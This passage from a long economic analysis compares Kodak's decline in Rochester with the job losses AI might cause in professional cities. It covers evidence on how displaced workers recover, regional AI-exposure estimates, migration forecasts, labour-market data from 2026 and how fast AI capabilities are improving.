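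EIG's argument that graduates move more readily is stronger. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor and colleagues found that import competition shifted high earners' work towards other regions and low earners' work away from them, although the shift for high earners was not statistically significant. *Places versus people* cites studies in which less educated people also moved during the rise and fall of coal, an industry that EIG uses as evidence for its own side. Moving also helps the people who leave more than the places they leave. An engineer who moves to Boston supports the claim that educated workers recover better, but the city left behind loses a skilled worker.

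### How much skilled people lose after a layoff

Most of the evidence so far covers everyone in an exposed industry or area, including people who kept their jobs. In studies that follow only people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, the advantage of skill looks much smaller. Autor and his co-authors acknowledge in *Trade Adjustment* that earlier studies of mass layoffs found similar losses at every skill level. Their explanation is that high earners tended to leave an exposed firm shortly before its mass layoff, presumably often by choice, while low earners tended to stay until it happened.

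A group's average loss from layoffs is the chance of a layoff multiplied by the loss that follows one. Suppose professionals have a 10% chance of a layoff that would cut their pay by 20%, and production workers have a 40% chance of one that would cut it by 10%. Professionals would lose 2% of their pay on average and production workers 4%, even though a laid-off professional would lose twice as large a share of pay. Much of EIG's evidence is about the average loss. If AI made layoffs as common among professionals as they once were in factories, the loss after a layoff would matter far more, and studies disagree about how that loss varies with education.

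Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review studies of how losses after displacement vary with education. Braga (2018) found that displacement cut the wages of people with bachelor's degrees by 20% and those of high-school dropouts by 3%, because the graduates had more training that only their old firm valued. Athey and others (2024), using Swedish records, found smaller losses among the more educated. Even with the losses Braga found, graduates can remain better off than dropouts. For example, someone whose salary falls from $100,000 to $80,000 still earns more than twice as much as a dropout whose pay falls from $35,000 to about $34,000. But the graduate's city loses about twenty times as much income, which reduces local spending and tax revenue.

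Long tenure also makes a layoff less likely, and on average it protected people from the China shock. But Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that workers with longer tenure lose more when they are laid off, and that the losses can last twenty years. Age matters too. Farber (2017) found that displaced people aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be back in work than those aged 35 to 44. Manning and Aguirre also cite Gathmann and others (2020), who found that workers over 50 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff, while younger workers had lost almost nothing because they were more willing to move.

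Recovery also depends on the occupation a displaced worker moves into. Neffke and others (2024) found that displaced people who moved into more demanding occupations caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding ones never did. Having to move into less demanding work is the main risk when a skill loses its value. A bookkeeper whose firm closes can work for another firm, but if software replaces bookkeepers everywhere, they have to start again in an occupation where their experience counts for less. Kodak's emulsion chemists faced a version of this problem because nobody needed their specialised knowledge of film, though they still had general training in chemistry.

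Moretti and Yi (2024), using records of firms that closed, found that people also recover better from job loss in large labour markets, especially graduates and people with specialised skills. A machine operator can find similar work in many towns, but a lens designer needs one of the few employers that design lenses. In a high-skill company town, the largest of those employers has just cut its staff. Graduates there miss much of the advantage a degree brings in a big city unless they move.

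Nokia's collapse is the closest direct test. Its former workers, especially the less skilled, did worse than similar workers laid off by other firms nearby. This fits the idea that losing a dominant employer is worse than an ordinary layoff.

### Which workers could adapt to losing a job to AI

Manning and Aguirre estimated which workers could cope if AI displaced them. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the US workforce, on four factors that the research above links to recovery: savings that workers can reach quickly, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how many workers live near them, and the share aged 55 or over. They then compared each occupation's score with its exposure to AI.

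Exposure and the capacity to adapt were positively correlated (0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million, or 71%, were in occupations with above-average capacity, such as managers and technical professionals. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of the whole workforce, were in the least adaptable quarter, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. According to eWeek's summary, *Brookings Warns Clerical Work Faces AI Displacement Risk*, office clerks, receptionists and secretaries tend to have less in savings, fewer skills that other employers want and fewer jobs nearby. Manning and Aguirre found that these workers make up an especially large share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West. A town with many graduates can therefore also have many workers whom a layoff would hit hard.

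The results support EIG on average, but the index has limits that matter for company towns. It gives every member of an occupation the same score, so a software developer in San Francisco with a thousand possible employers scores the same as one in a city with three. The index is also only a ranking, so workers with above-average capacity are better placed than those in other occupations but may still not do well. Its measure of transferable skills relies on official projections of which occupations will grow. If AI shrinks several related professions at once, a developer who could have become a data analyst may find that analysts are losing their jobs too.

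Savings also help less than their place in the index might suggest. According to studies in the same review, they let people search for longer and cut their spending less, but do little to raise the pay of the next job. Card and others (2007) found no meaningful wage gain from severance worth two months' earnings. For the city, the main benefit of savings may be that they support spending. Danish households cut their spending by only 30% of the income they lost after displacement, and ready savings covered much of the difference. A well-off engineer who is out of work can keep spending at local businesses for a while, which may be one reason local multipliers turn out low.

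Retraining is the other common hope. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, models a US labour market in which AI becomes 90% cheaper to adopt and affects nine times as much work over twenty years. Long-run unemployment in the model stays below 6.5%, partly because workers retrain. A rate of 6.5% would still be about two points above today's, and the model assumes workers are more willing to change occupation than most factory workers were after 2000. Graduates may retrain more readily, but the China shock gives little evidence on the older specialists who would find it hardest.

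### What Rochester adds

In the usual account of Rochester, Kodak's skilled workers mostly found work and the less skilled people around them did worse. This is probably right, but it relies mostly on press reports, and no study followed Kodak's laid-off workers as *Trade Adjustment* followed people in exposed industries. Some of the skilled workers who found work may have taken a large pay cut, and others retired early or left the area.

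The research gives reasons to expect that Kodak's engineers would fare better than the typical worker in a mass layoff. Kodak declined slowly, so the most employable could leave before their jobs were cut, while firms elsewhere were still hiring engineers. The engineers most at risk were over 50, had worked at Kodak for decades and specialised in film, and Rochester had few other large employers of chemists. They were more likely to end up with lower pay than to be unemployed for long. Wages in Rochester did fall from above the national average to below it, although the loss of well-paid production jobs could explain much of that.

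Rochester's total employment held up in much the way that Autor and his co-authors describe. Hospitals and schools added jobs, but they hired mostly people whose training differed from that of the workers Kodak laid off. A coating-machine operator who lost a job at Kodak had less savings than an engineer and no nursing licence.

EIG's claim about people therefore fits Rochester better than its claim about places. The engineers who left for Boston or California recovered there, but the metro area still has fewer jobs than in 2000, even though it has a research university, a long record of invention and a slightly larger share of graduates than the country as a whole.

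## Where would job losses from AI fall, and how concentrated would they be?

Forecasters largely agree on which places AI would affect most. San Jose, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, D.C., come near the top of almost every list, and places that rely on factories, farms or tourism come near the bottom. Forecasters disagree about how much worse the top places would fare. EIG calculates that the ten most exposed commuting zones are only 1.2 times as exposed to AI as the average one, while Digital Planet expects losses in the knowledge centres heavy enough to create a new Rust Belt. Kodak's decline hit one city while most of the country was growing, so Rochester is a closer precedent if Digital Planet is right.

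### How researchers build the maps

Most maps of local exposure to AI start from the same ratings. Tyna Eloundou and others (2024) had human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judge which work tasks AI could help people finish in half the time or less. Researchers then weight each occupation's share of such tasks by its share of local jobs.

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* applies the ratings to official job counts for 738 occupations. Exposure is 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas, and averages 35% in metro areas and 30% elsewhere. It is low in the Midwestern factory cities of Toledo and Fort Wayne. Within California, exposure ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose, to 26.7% in rural Mono County.

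Brookings describes San Jose's 43% as the share of workers who could see at least half of their tasks change. But its method, which multiplies each occupation's rating by its number of jobs, gives the average share of tasks exposed. In a town where AI could speed up 40% of the tasks in every job, that average would be 40%, but the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed would be zero. The ranking of places probably holds despite this problem, but the percentages are hard to interpret.

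Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, uses job advertisements instead of job counts. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change how people perform them, and calculated the share of highly exposed skills in each sector. It then weighted the sectors by their share of each metro area's advertisements in the year to May 2026. San Jose scores 59, Seattle 57, Washington 54, San Francisco 53 and Austin 52. The average across 386 metro areas is 44, and the lowest scores are about 40.

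Two much smaller places, Huntsville (about 49) and Lexington Park, Maryland (about 50), are also in Indeed's top ten. Lexington Park has a large naval air station that tests new military technology. Both places are closer to being high-skill company towns than San Jose is.

Job advertisements are an awkward way to measure a local economy. A hospital that constantly replaces its staff advertises far more than an insurer whose staff stay for decades, so the hospital counts for more in the score. If AI led Seattle's software firms to stop hiring, their advertisements would also disappear from the total, and Seattle would look less exposed just as AI began to harm its job market. Indeed reports that postings are already somewhat lower overall in highly exposed metro areas.

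Digital Planet estimates that AI will eliminate 9.3 million jobs, about 6% of the 151 million it analysed, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million, or about 2% to 13%. According to its methodology, the calculation starts with records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do, and assumes that the most heavily automated kind of task is already 25% automated. It then moves every task five steps along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and levels off. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, one at 10% reaches 94%, and one at 25% reaches 98%.

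Digital Planet turns those percentages into job losses with a formula that Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from how employment changed in recent decades as occupations gained and lost tasks. It then reduces the predicted losses in physical jobs, in some cases to zero.

The 25% starting point and the five steps are both assumptions. According to the methodology, the steps have no set conversion to calendar years, yet the headline forecast covers the next two to five years. The index is better understood as a scenario, although the Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* describes it as measuring actual vulnerability to job loss. Its ranking of places is more reliable than its total.

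In that scenario, Silicon Valley loses a larger share of its jobs than any other big metro area. New York loses more than 600,000 of its roughly 9 million jobs, or about 7%. The 25 metro areas at highest risk include the university towns of Durham–Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor.

Some of Digital Planet's other figures make the job losses look more concentrated than they would be. It puts four in ten of the lost jobs in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois, but those five states have about 37% of the US population. Chakravorti told Fortune that 14 knowledge-driven metro areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing, as Angelo reported. It is unclear whether he was comparing percentages or totals. If he meant totals, New York's size would account for much of the difference.

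### Why the estimates of concentration differ

The table compares the most affected place with the average on each map, and adds EIG's figure for the China shock.

| Source | What it estimates | Most affected | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | exposure to AI | San Jose, 43% | all metro areas, 35% | 1.2 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | exposed skills in job advertisements | San Jose, 59 | all metro areas, 44 | 1.3 |
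| EIG | exposure to AI | top ten commuting zones | all commuting zones | 1.2 |
| Digital Planet | predicted job loss | District of Columbia, 11.3% | whole country, 6.2% | 1.8 |
| EIG | exposure to Chinese imports | top ten commuting zones | all commuting zones | 5.8 |

Exposure to AI is spread evenly because every city needs accountants, receptionists, teachers and managers, whereas not every city needed a shoe factory. Digital Planet's predicted job losses vary more than exposure because its formula widens the differences between jobs. Digital Planet predicts that the information sector, which includes software and publishing, will lose 18.3% of its jobs, and that hotels and restaurants will lose 0.6%. A metro area with many software firms therefore differs more from the average in predicted losses than in exposure.

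The choice of area also changes the result. Washington State's Employment Security Department published estimates in November 2026 showing that 30% of jobs in Seattle–King County were in exposed occupations, compared with 25% in the whole state and only 13% in its north central and south central parts (The Seattle Focal, *State report*, 2026). Seattle is therefore 1.2 times as exposed as the state but 2.3 times as exposed as its least exposed regions. Similarly, the District of Columbia scores high in the table because it is a city centre full of offices, without the suburbs that a metro area would include.

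Estimates of exposure to AI depend on the method, even when they rely on similar ratings. Brookings and the state both use ratings of whether AI could save substantial time on a task, but Brookings puts King County's exposure at around 40% and the state puts it at 30%. The methods differ because one uses an average and the other a cut-off, and because the state kept the 11% of its jobs it could not rate in the total. Leaving those jobs out would raise the statewide share to 28%. EIG classes 27% of US workers as exposed if AI could do at least half of their tasks, but less than 1% if the cut-off is 90%. At every cut-off EIG uses, exposed workers differ in schooling and pay from workers hit by the China shock.

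The ratio of 1.2 can understate the effect on the most exposed places. About 5% of US workers were highly exposed to Chinese imports. If the average commuting zone had the same share, the ten worst-hit zones, at 5.8 times the average, had about 29%. The same calculation for AI, 27% times 1.2, gives about 32%. These estimates are rough because EIG counts each zone equally, whatever its size. Still, they suggest that the hardest-hit places could be about as exposed to AI as the hardest-hit factory towns were to Chinese imports. AI exposure looks less concentrated mainly because everywhere else is exposed too.

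EIG thinks job losses are easier to absorb when they are spread evenly. About 30 million US jobs disappear through layoffs and closures every year, and most people who lose them find others. The Federal Reserve can also respond to widespread losses by cutting interest rates, which it cannot do for a single town. Digital Planet's estimate of 9.3 million lost jobs over two to five years would add between 6% and 15% to the annual total. But in ordinary years about as many jobs are created as lost, so the effect depends a good deal on how many jobs AI creates.

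If job losses from AI are spread evenly across regions, workers also can't escape them by moving. Someone who lost a job in a shoe town could in principle move to a city that Chinese imports had not affected, but a claims adjuster who loses a job to AI in Hartford would find insurers in Des Moines buying the same software.

### A worked example

Suppose two metro areas have 500,000 jobs each. In the first, 30% of jobs are exposed, and in the second 25% are, the same shares as Seattle–King County and Washington State. If AI eliminates a fifth of the exposed jobs in each:

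- the first loses 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of its jobs, or 30,000;
- the second loses 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, or 25,000.

The two losses differ only slightly, and both are large. Rochester lost 2.8% of its jobs in the worst year of the Great Recession, and Boeing's cuts in Seattle were equal to 10% of local jobs. The pace also matters. A loss of 6% in two years would be like a bad recession that lasts twice as long as usual. Over ten years it would be 0.6% a year, slower than Kodak's cuts in the mid-1980s, and growth elsewhere could hide it.

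These are direct losses only. Some of the jobs would be in firms that sell outside the region, and losing those jobs would also take customers from some local shops and services. But many exposed jobs, such as a clerk's at a dental practice, themselves depend on local spending, so it would be wrong to apply a local multiplier to all 30,000.

The example's weakest assumption is that employers eliminate a fifth of exposed jobs in both places. If employers in the first metro area adopted AI faster and eliminated a third of its exposed jobs, it would lose 10% of all its jobs, twice as much as the second. The American Economic Association's summary of research by Eeckhout and others (2026) on earlier office technology gives some reason to expect such a difference. Software costs about the same everywhere, but staff cost more where housing is expensive, so firms in expensive cities gain more by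 replacing staff with software. Metro areas with high rents had a larger share of routine office jobs than others in 1990 but a smaller share by 2015. If employers use AI in the same way, San Jose and New York would lose more jobs than expected from their exposure alone.

AI adoption varies by region, though the gap looks modest so far. In late June 2026, 23.7% of businesses in Washington State used AI, compared with 20.6% nationally, according to The Seattle Focal. Adoption varied much more by industry, from 43.5% in information to 5.6% in farming, forestry and fishing.

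Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, score occupations in five technology regions by how much of the work AI agents could do from start to finish. The scores use national data except for each region's adoption curve, which Gupta and Kumar set by judgement, using evidence such as patents, venture capital and surveys. They put adoption in 2030 at 0.91 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.69 in New York. A paralegal in San Francisco would therefore score about a third higher than one doing identical work in New York. This gap comes entirely from the assumed curves, so it is not evidence that San Francisco would lose more jobs.

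The example also assumes that the exposed jobs are spread across many separate employers. With hundreds of firms, some would cut deeply and others hardly at all, so the total would probably be near the average. In Huntsville or Lexington Park, one decision by a government agency could eliminate a large share of the exposed jobs or almost none of them. Two places with the same expected loss can therefore face very different risks of disastrous job losses.

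Studies of earlier forms of AI offer some evidence on whether exposure leads to job losses, but their findings differ. Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) compared US commuting zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020 and found that employment did worse in zones more exposed to AI, after accounting for the spread of industrial robots and other computer technology. The OECD's work on digital patents found small gains in exposed regions. Both cover years when AI mostly made predictions and recommendations, before it could write a report or a computer program, so neither is a firm basis for a number like the one-fifth in the example.

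### Would displaced graduates move to places like Rochester?

If jobs disappear in San Jose and Boston, some of the people who held them may leave. Abrahams, of Louisiana State University, and Levy, of MIT, expect cities like Rochester to gain from this. They studied how people and places adjusted to the fall in manufacturing employment after 1980 and applied the same patterns to office work. They also expect demand for four-year degrees to fall. Jayakumar (2024), in *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*, reproduces the abstract of their paper on whether Savannah could be the next San Jose.

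Abrahams and Levy estimate that AI will affect nearly 20% of the workforce. According to Morris, their list of 23 metro areas includes Rochester, Buffalo, Milwaukee, Scranton, Dayton, Savannah and Houston, and each area had to be larger than the median. The share of graduates was another condition because educated people tend to prefer living near other educated people.

Rochester's cheap housing is the best argument for the forecast. Someone who sold a house in San Jose could buy one in Rochester outright and live on a much lower salary. But renters couldn't do this, and owners would have to sell before prices fell. If AI cut enough well-paid jobs in San Jose to push people out, house prices there would probably fall too.

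The list shows where displaced graduates might like to live, but not where they could find work. A metro area has low exposure partly because it has few of the jobs these graduates do. A financial analyst who moves from Boston to Scranton leaves a city with hundreds of employers for one with far fewer, and those employers can buy the same AI. Rochester's professional and business services were already shrinking in 2026. One reader of Morris's article objected that a city that had prospered by attracting highly educated workers should not look forward to becoming a refuge for those who could not compete.

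The cities that people are expected to leave also have a good record of recovery. Abrahams and Levy acknowledge that San Jose, San Francisco, Washington, New York and Boston have been among the most resilient in the country, according to The Star's *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America*. Seattle in the 1970s also recovered, although largely because Boeing did.

Past migration gives the forecast mixed support. The Press Democrat's *'Superstar' cities thrived on college graduates. Now they're leaving* reports that more college-educated workers have been leaving San Francisco, San Jose, Los Angeles and Washington than moving in. This fits the forecast, but the most likely causes are housing costs and remote work during the pandemic. For most of this century, all the net gains from graduates moving within the country have also gone to metro areas with at least a million people.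 Rochester is just above that size, but Savannah, Scranton and most of the others on the list are smaller.

Americans also move less than they used to. Coate and Mangum (2026), in *Fast Locations and Slowing Mobility*, attribute most of the decline to people becoming more attached to home in places that grew quickly in the twentieth century, where many residents used to be newcomers who soon moved on. A displaced software developer in Austin or Seattle may therefore be less willing to leave than a similar person was in 1990. Rochester could still gain, because even a small fraction of the people displaced in New York would be a large number for a metro area of a million. But there is no sign of an influx so far, and the area's employment was lower in September 2026 than a year before.

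### What had happened by late 2026

So far, the clearest change is in hiring. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if 2005–19 growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall came from people not being hired, so little of it appeared in layoff figures.

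The shortfall of 1.5 million, about 4.5% of the expected total, is an upper limit on AI's effect so far. The researchers who produced the estimate point out that interest rates also rose and that employers had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. April 2023 was probably close to the top of that hiring boom, so counting from then makes the fall look larger.

Young workers have been affected most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. After allowing for anything that affected a whole firm, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to those in less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI automates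 work rather than assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home.

This is the strongest evidence that AI has already displaced people, since a rise in interest rates that hurt a whole firm would not produce the gap. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone in the group turns 26 within four years, so the group shrinks quickly whenever employers stop recruiting for a certain kind of job, for any reason, while experienced staff stay on the payroll.

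The effect on the whole economy is small. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated in January 2026 that if the entire fall in young workers' employment had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, or roughly 170,000 people. He also cautioned that something else connected with AI exposure, such as education, might have caused the fall.

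The timing is also disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* treats the spread of generative AI as the turning point, but *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) places the start of the decline earlier. It compares unemployment risk in high- and low-exposure occupations each quarter, adjusting for the usual seasonal gap between them. Conditions in the exposed occupations, and graduates' chances of entering them, had begun to worsen before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI cannot have started a decline that began before employers had it, though it may have prolonged the decline.

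Employers' own explanations do little to show how many jobs AI has eliminated. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted about 55,000 layoffs that companies linked to AI in 2025, which is about 0.2% of the jobs that disappear in a normal year. Some of those layoffs may have other causes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused some firms of blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Angelo says that Meta and Microsoft also cut staff to free up money for AI infrastructure, so AI spending can lead to layoffs even when no software can do the work.

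Studies disagree about how AI has affected pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in what they call real wage growth after 2023. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000, so the figure seems to describe a fall in the level of pay rather than in its growth rate.

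Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the largest losses among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and no significant change among top earners. This is surprising because, if AI were causing the losses, one would expect at least some among well-paid analysts and programmers.

A rise in average earnings could also mislead. If a firm has eight senior staff on $120,000 and two juniors on $60,000, average pay is $108,000. If it stops employing juniors, the average rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. All three studies are national, so they can't show whether pay has fallen in San Jose relative to Rochester.

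Metro areas' unemployment rates do not clearly match the maps of AI exposure. Over the year to June 2026, the rate fell in 27 large metro areas and rose in 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026). Raleigh, which Digital Planet ranks among the most vulnerable, tied for the lowest rate, at 3.1%. Fresno, in California's farming country, had the highest, at 7.7%. In Washington, D.C., the rate rose slightly, from 3.9% to 4.1%. Places with many graduates had low unemployment long before AI, so changes in the rate are a better test of AI's effect than its level, and so far the changes are small.

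The best local evidence comes from California, where people who apply for unemployment benefits state their previous occupation. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted the claims by how exposed each occupation is to AI and found no statewide surge. Workers from the most exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the rise was not statistically significant.

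In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after November 2022 and were still elevated in May 2026. Across California, claims by people with bachelor's degrees in these occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month to more than 22,000 in July 2023, then fell to about 16,000, still nearly a quarter higher than at the start.

Technology firms were also undoing their pandemic hiring in those years, which probably explains most of the jump in 2023. As Hyman and colleagues argue, this explanation is less convincing for 2026. But the average AI exposure of people claiming benefits in the Bay Area began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, which fits the view that something else started the trend. AI has probably added to job losses there, but nobody can yet separate its effect from that of other causes.

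Hyman and colleagues tested whether the method could detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, disproportionately from AI-exposed occupations, and about 58% of the affected staff filed within ten weeks. A large wave of AI layoffs elsewhere in California would therefore probably have been visible. None has appeared since the study. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), highly exposed workers filed about 49,800 new claims a month in the three months to October, 1.3% fewer than in the previous reading.

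Benefit claims can't show a hiring freeze, however. Graduates who never get a first job usually haven't earned enough to claim, and Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among young people, in contrast to the payroll records. A metro area could lose thousands of office jobs over several years with hardly any increase in claims if employers didn't replace people who retired or left.

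## Where does the comparison between Kodak and AI break down?

Anyone who uses Rochester to predict what AI will do to a city of professionals makes six assumptions, usually without spelling them out:

1. Displaced people have skills that employers elsewhere still want.
2. The job losses take decades.
3. Customers do not respond to cheaper work by buying so much more of it that the jobs come back.
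4. An unrelated local industry grows in the meantime.
5. The rest of the country keeps growing, and the loss is too local for national economic policy to address.
6. One employer dominates the city.

All six were more or less true of Rochester. A city hit by AI would do worse than Rochester did if skills lose their value everywhere or the losses come quickly. It would do better if lower prices led customers to buy much more of the work, or if the Federal Reserve could soften the losses.

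### A dead product and an automated task

Digital cameras made Kodak's film obsolete. Once people stopped buying it, Kodak needed fewer emulsion chemists, but also fewer accountants, electricians and lawyers. Most of their skills were still useful to other employers. An accountant could do the same work at a hospital, and a mechanical engineer could design car parts instead of film-coating machines. Only people who specialized in film itself had knowledge that no other employer wanted.

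Digital photography replaced Kodak's main product, film, but AI replaces tasks. If software can assess car insurance claims, insurers need fewer claims adjusters even if they sell as many policies as before. AI could therefore hurt a single occupation across nearly all employers, while the collapse of film hurt Kodak workers in almost every occupation.

This difference matters most to people looking for a new job. Suppose a country has 1.5 million accountants and 120,000 openings for accountants a year. If a film company lays off 1,000 of them, they need less than 1% of those openings. If AI lets every employer manage with 5% fewer accountants, 75,000 people would be looking for work. Employers would also leave some retirees' jobs unfilled, which might halve the openings to 60,000. The displaced accountants would then outnumber the openings, even before counting new graduates.

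Kodak's engineers could join another local firm, move to Boston or California, start a company or retire. Only retirement would work the same way for people who lose their jobs to AI. Joining another firm, locally or elsewhere, depends on that firm needing the same skill, which it may not if AI can do the work. Starting a company might become easier, because AI can do work that founders once hired people to do, but the company would then create fewer local jobs.

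Rochester is therefore probably too optimistic a precedent for what happens to displaced people, and how much so depends on how tightly the tasks in a job are bound together. A lawyer whose software drafts every contract still has to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result, and a firm can't easily give that part to someone who doesn't know the law. A clerk who checks invoices and enters them in a ledger has less protection. EIG accepts that automation's effects on jobs and pay vary greatly with this bundling, and cites several recent economic studies of it.

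AI is less harmful to the employer than digital photography was to Kodak. An insurer that handles its claims with half the staff should become more profitable, so it can afford severance and pensions. The city would lose much of the payroll but keep a large taxpayer, because the insurer would still pay property tax on its headquarters.

### Thirty years or a few months

Between 1982 and 2012, Kodak's local workforce shrank by about 7% a year on average, halving roughly every ten years. AI is improving far faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which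 is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would take it to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. But at the current pace, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

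A more serious objection is that tests are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress. If the gap stayed that size, AI's performance on real work would trail its test results by about that long, far less than Kodak's thirty years. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

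AI also does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kinniment and colleagues, however, found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. On this evidence, AI is likely to reach a company's claims department and routine programming before its research laboratory, so scientists in a high-skill company town may have longer than office staff before AI affects their jobs.

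Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

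Kodak's history only partly supports them. Much of the long delay between its first digital camera and the collapse of film came from technical limits, and customers switched quickly once the cameras were good enough. Kodak's local workforce shrank by about 12% a year between 2002 and 2012, which halved it every five or six years. Professionals already have the equipment they need for AI. Arguing against its own position, EIG concedes that replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent.

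Layoffs become necessary when a firm shrinks faster than its staff leave anyway. If 3% of employees retire each year and 5% quit for other jobs, the firm can shrink by 8% a year without layoffs, halving in about eight years. Kodak shrank by an average of 7% a year, which was below that rate, but by 12% a year after 2002, which was above it. People can quit for other jobs only when other employers are hiring. If AI hit every employer at once and the quit rate fell to 2%, the firm could shrink by only 5% a year without layoffs, and would take more than thirteen years to halve. A pace of cuts that was bearable in Rochester could therefore mean mass layoffs in a city hit by AI.

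### When cheaper work brings more work

Lower prices could not have saved film, because by the 2000s few people wanted it at any price. Professional work may be different. For example, a lawyer could gain clients if contracts became cheaper. EIG cites Bessen (2019) for the point that employment can rise even when software takes over many tasks, if lower prices increase demand enough.

How strongly they need to respond is easy to calculate. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI divides the hours of work in each contract by *k*, and the price falls in proportion. Then:

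jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = *k*^(*e* − 1)

If the hours halve (*k* = 2), 29% of the jobs disappear with an elasticity of 0.5. The number of jobs stays the same with an elasticity of 1 and rises by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5.

Demand for insurance probably grows little when prices fall, because a household with one car needs only one policy. Demand for software looks much less limited, since most firms have tasks they would automate if programmers cost less. A city of insurers might therefore lose more jobs than a city of software developers, even if AI speeds up the work by the same amount in both.

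Extra demand helps professionals only as long as each extra contract or program still takes some of their time. People take far more pictures than they did in 1982, for example, because each one costs almost nothing. But a digital picture needs hardly any labour, so the extra pictures brought back almost none of Kodak's jobs.

Recent job losses in the media are discouraging, though they have several causes. According to Gioino, US film and sound recording lost 120,000 jobs, or 27%, between August 2022 and August 2026, while AI tools that produce images and music cheaply were spreading. The 2023 strikes by writers and actors caused part of the fall. Film, broadcasting and publishing together lost about 189,000 jobs, while performing arts and spectator sports, where people gather in person, gained about 67,000, just over a third as many.

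### Growth in the same cities

The hospitals that kept Rochester's job total steady had nothing to do with film. With AI, the industry that causes the losses may also create the new jobs, and in the same cities. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* found that ten metro areas had more than 60% of generative AI job advertisements in the year to July 2023, and that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had nearly a quarter. Those figures are old, and they cover jobs building the technology rather than using it.

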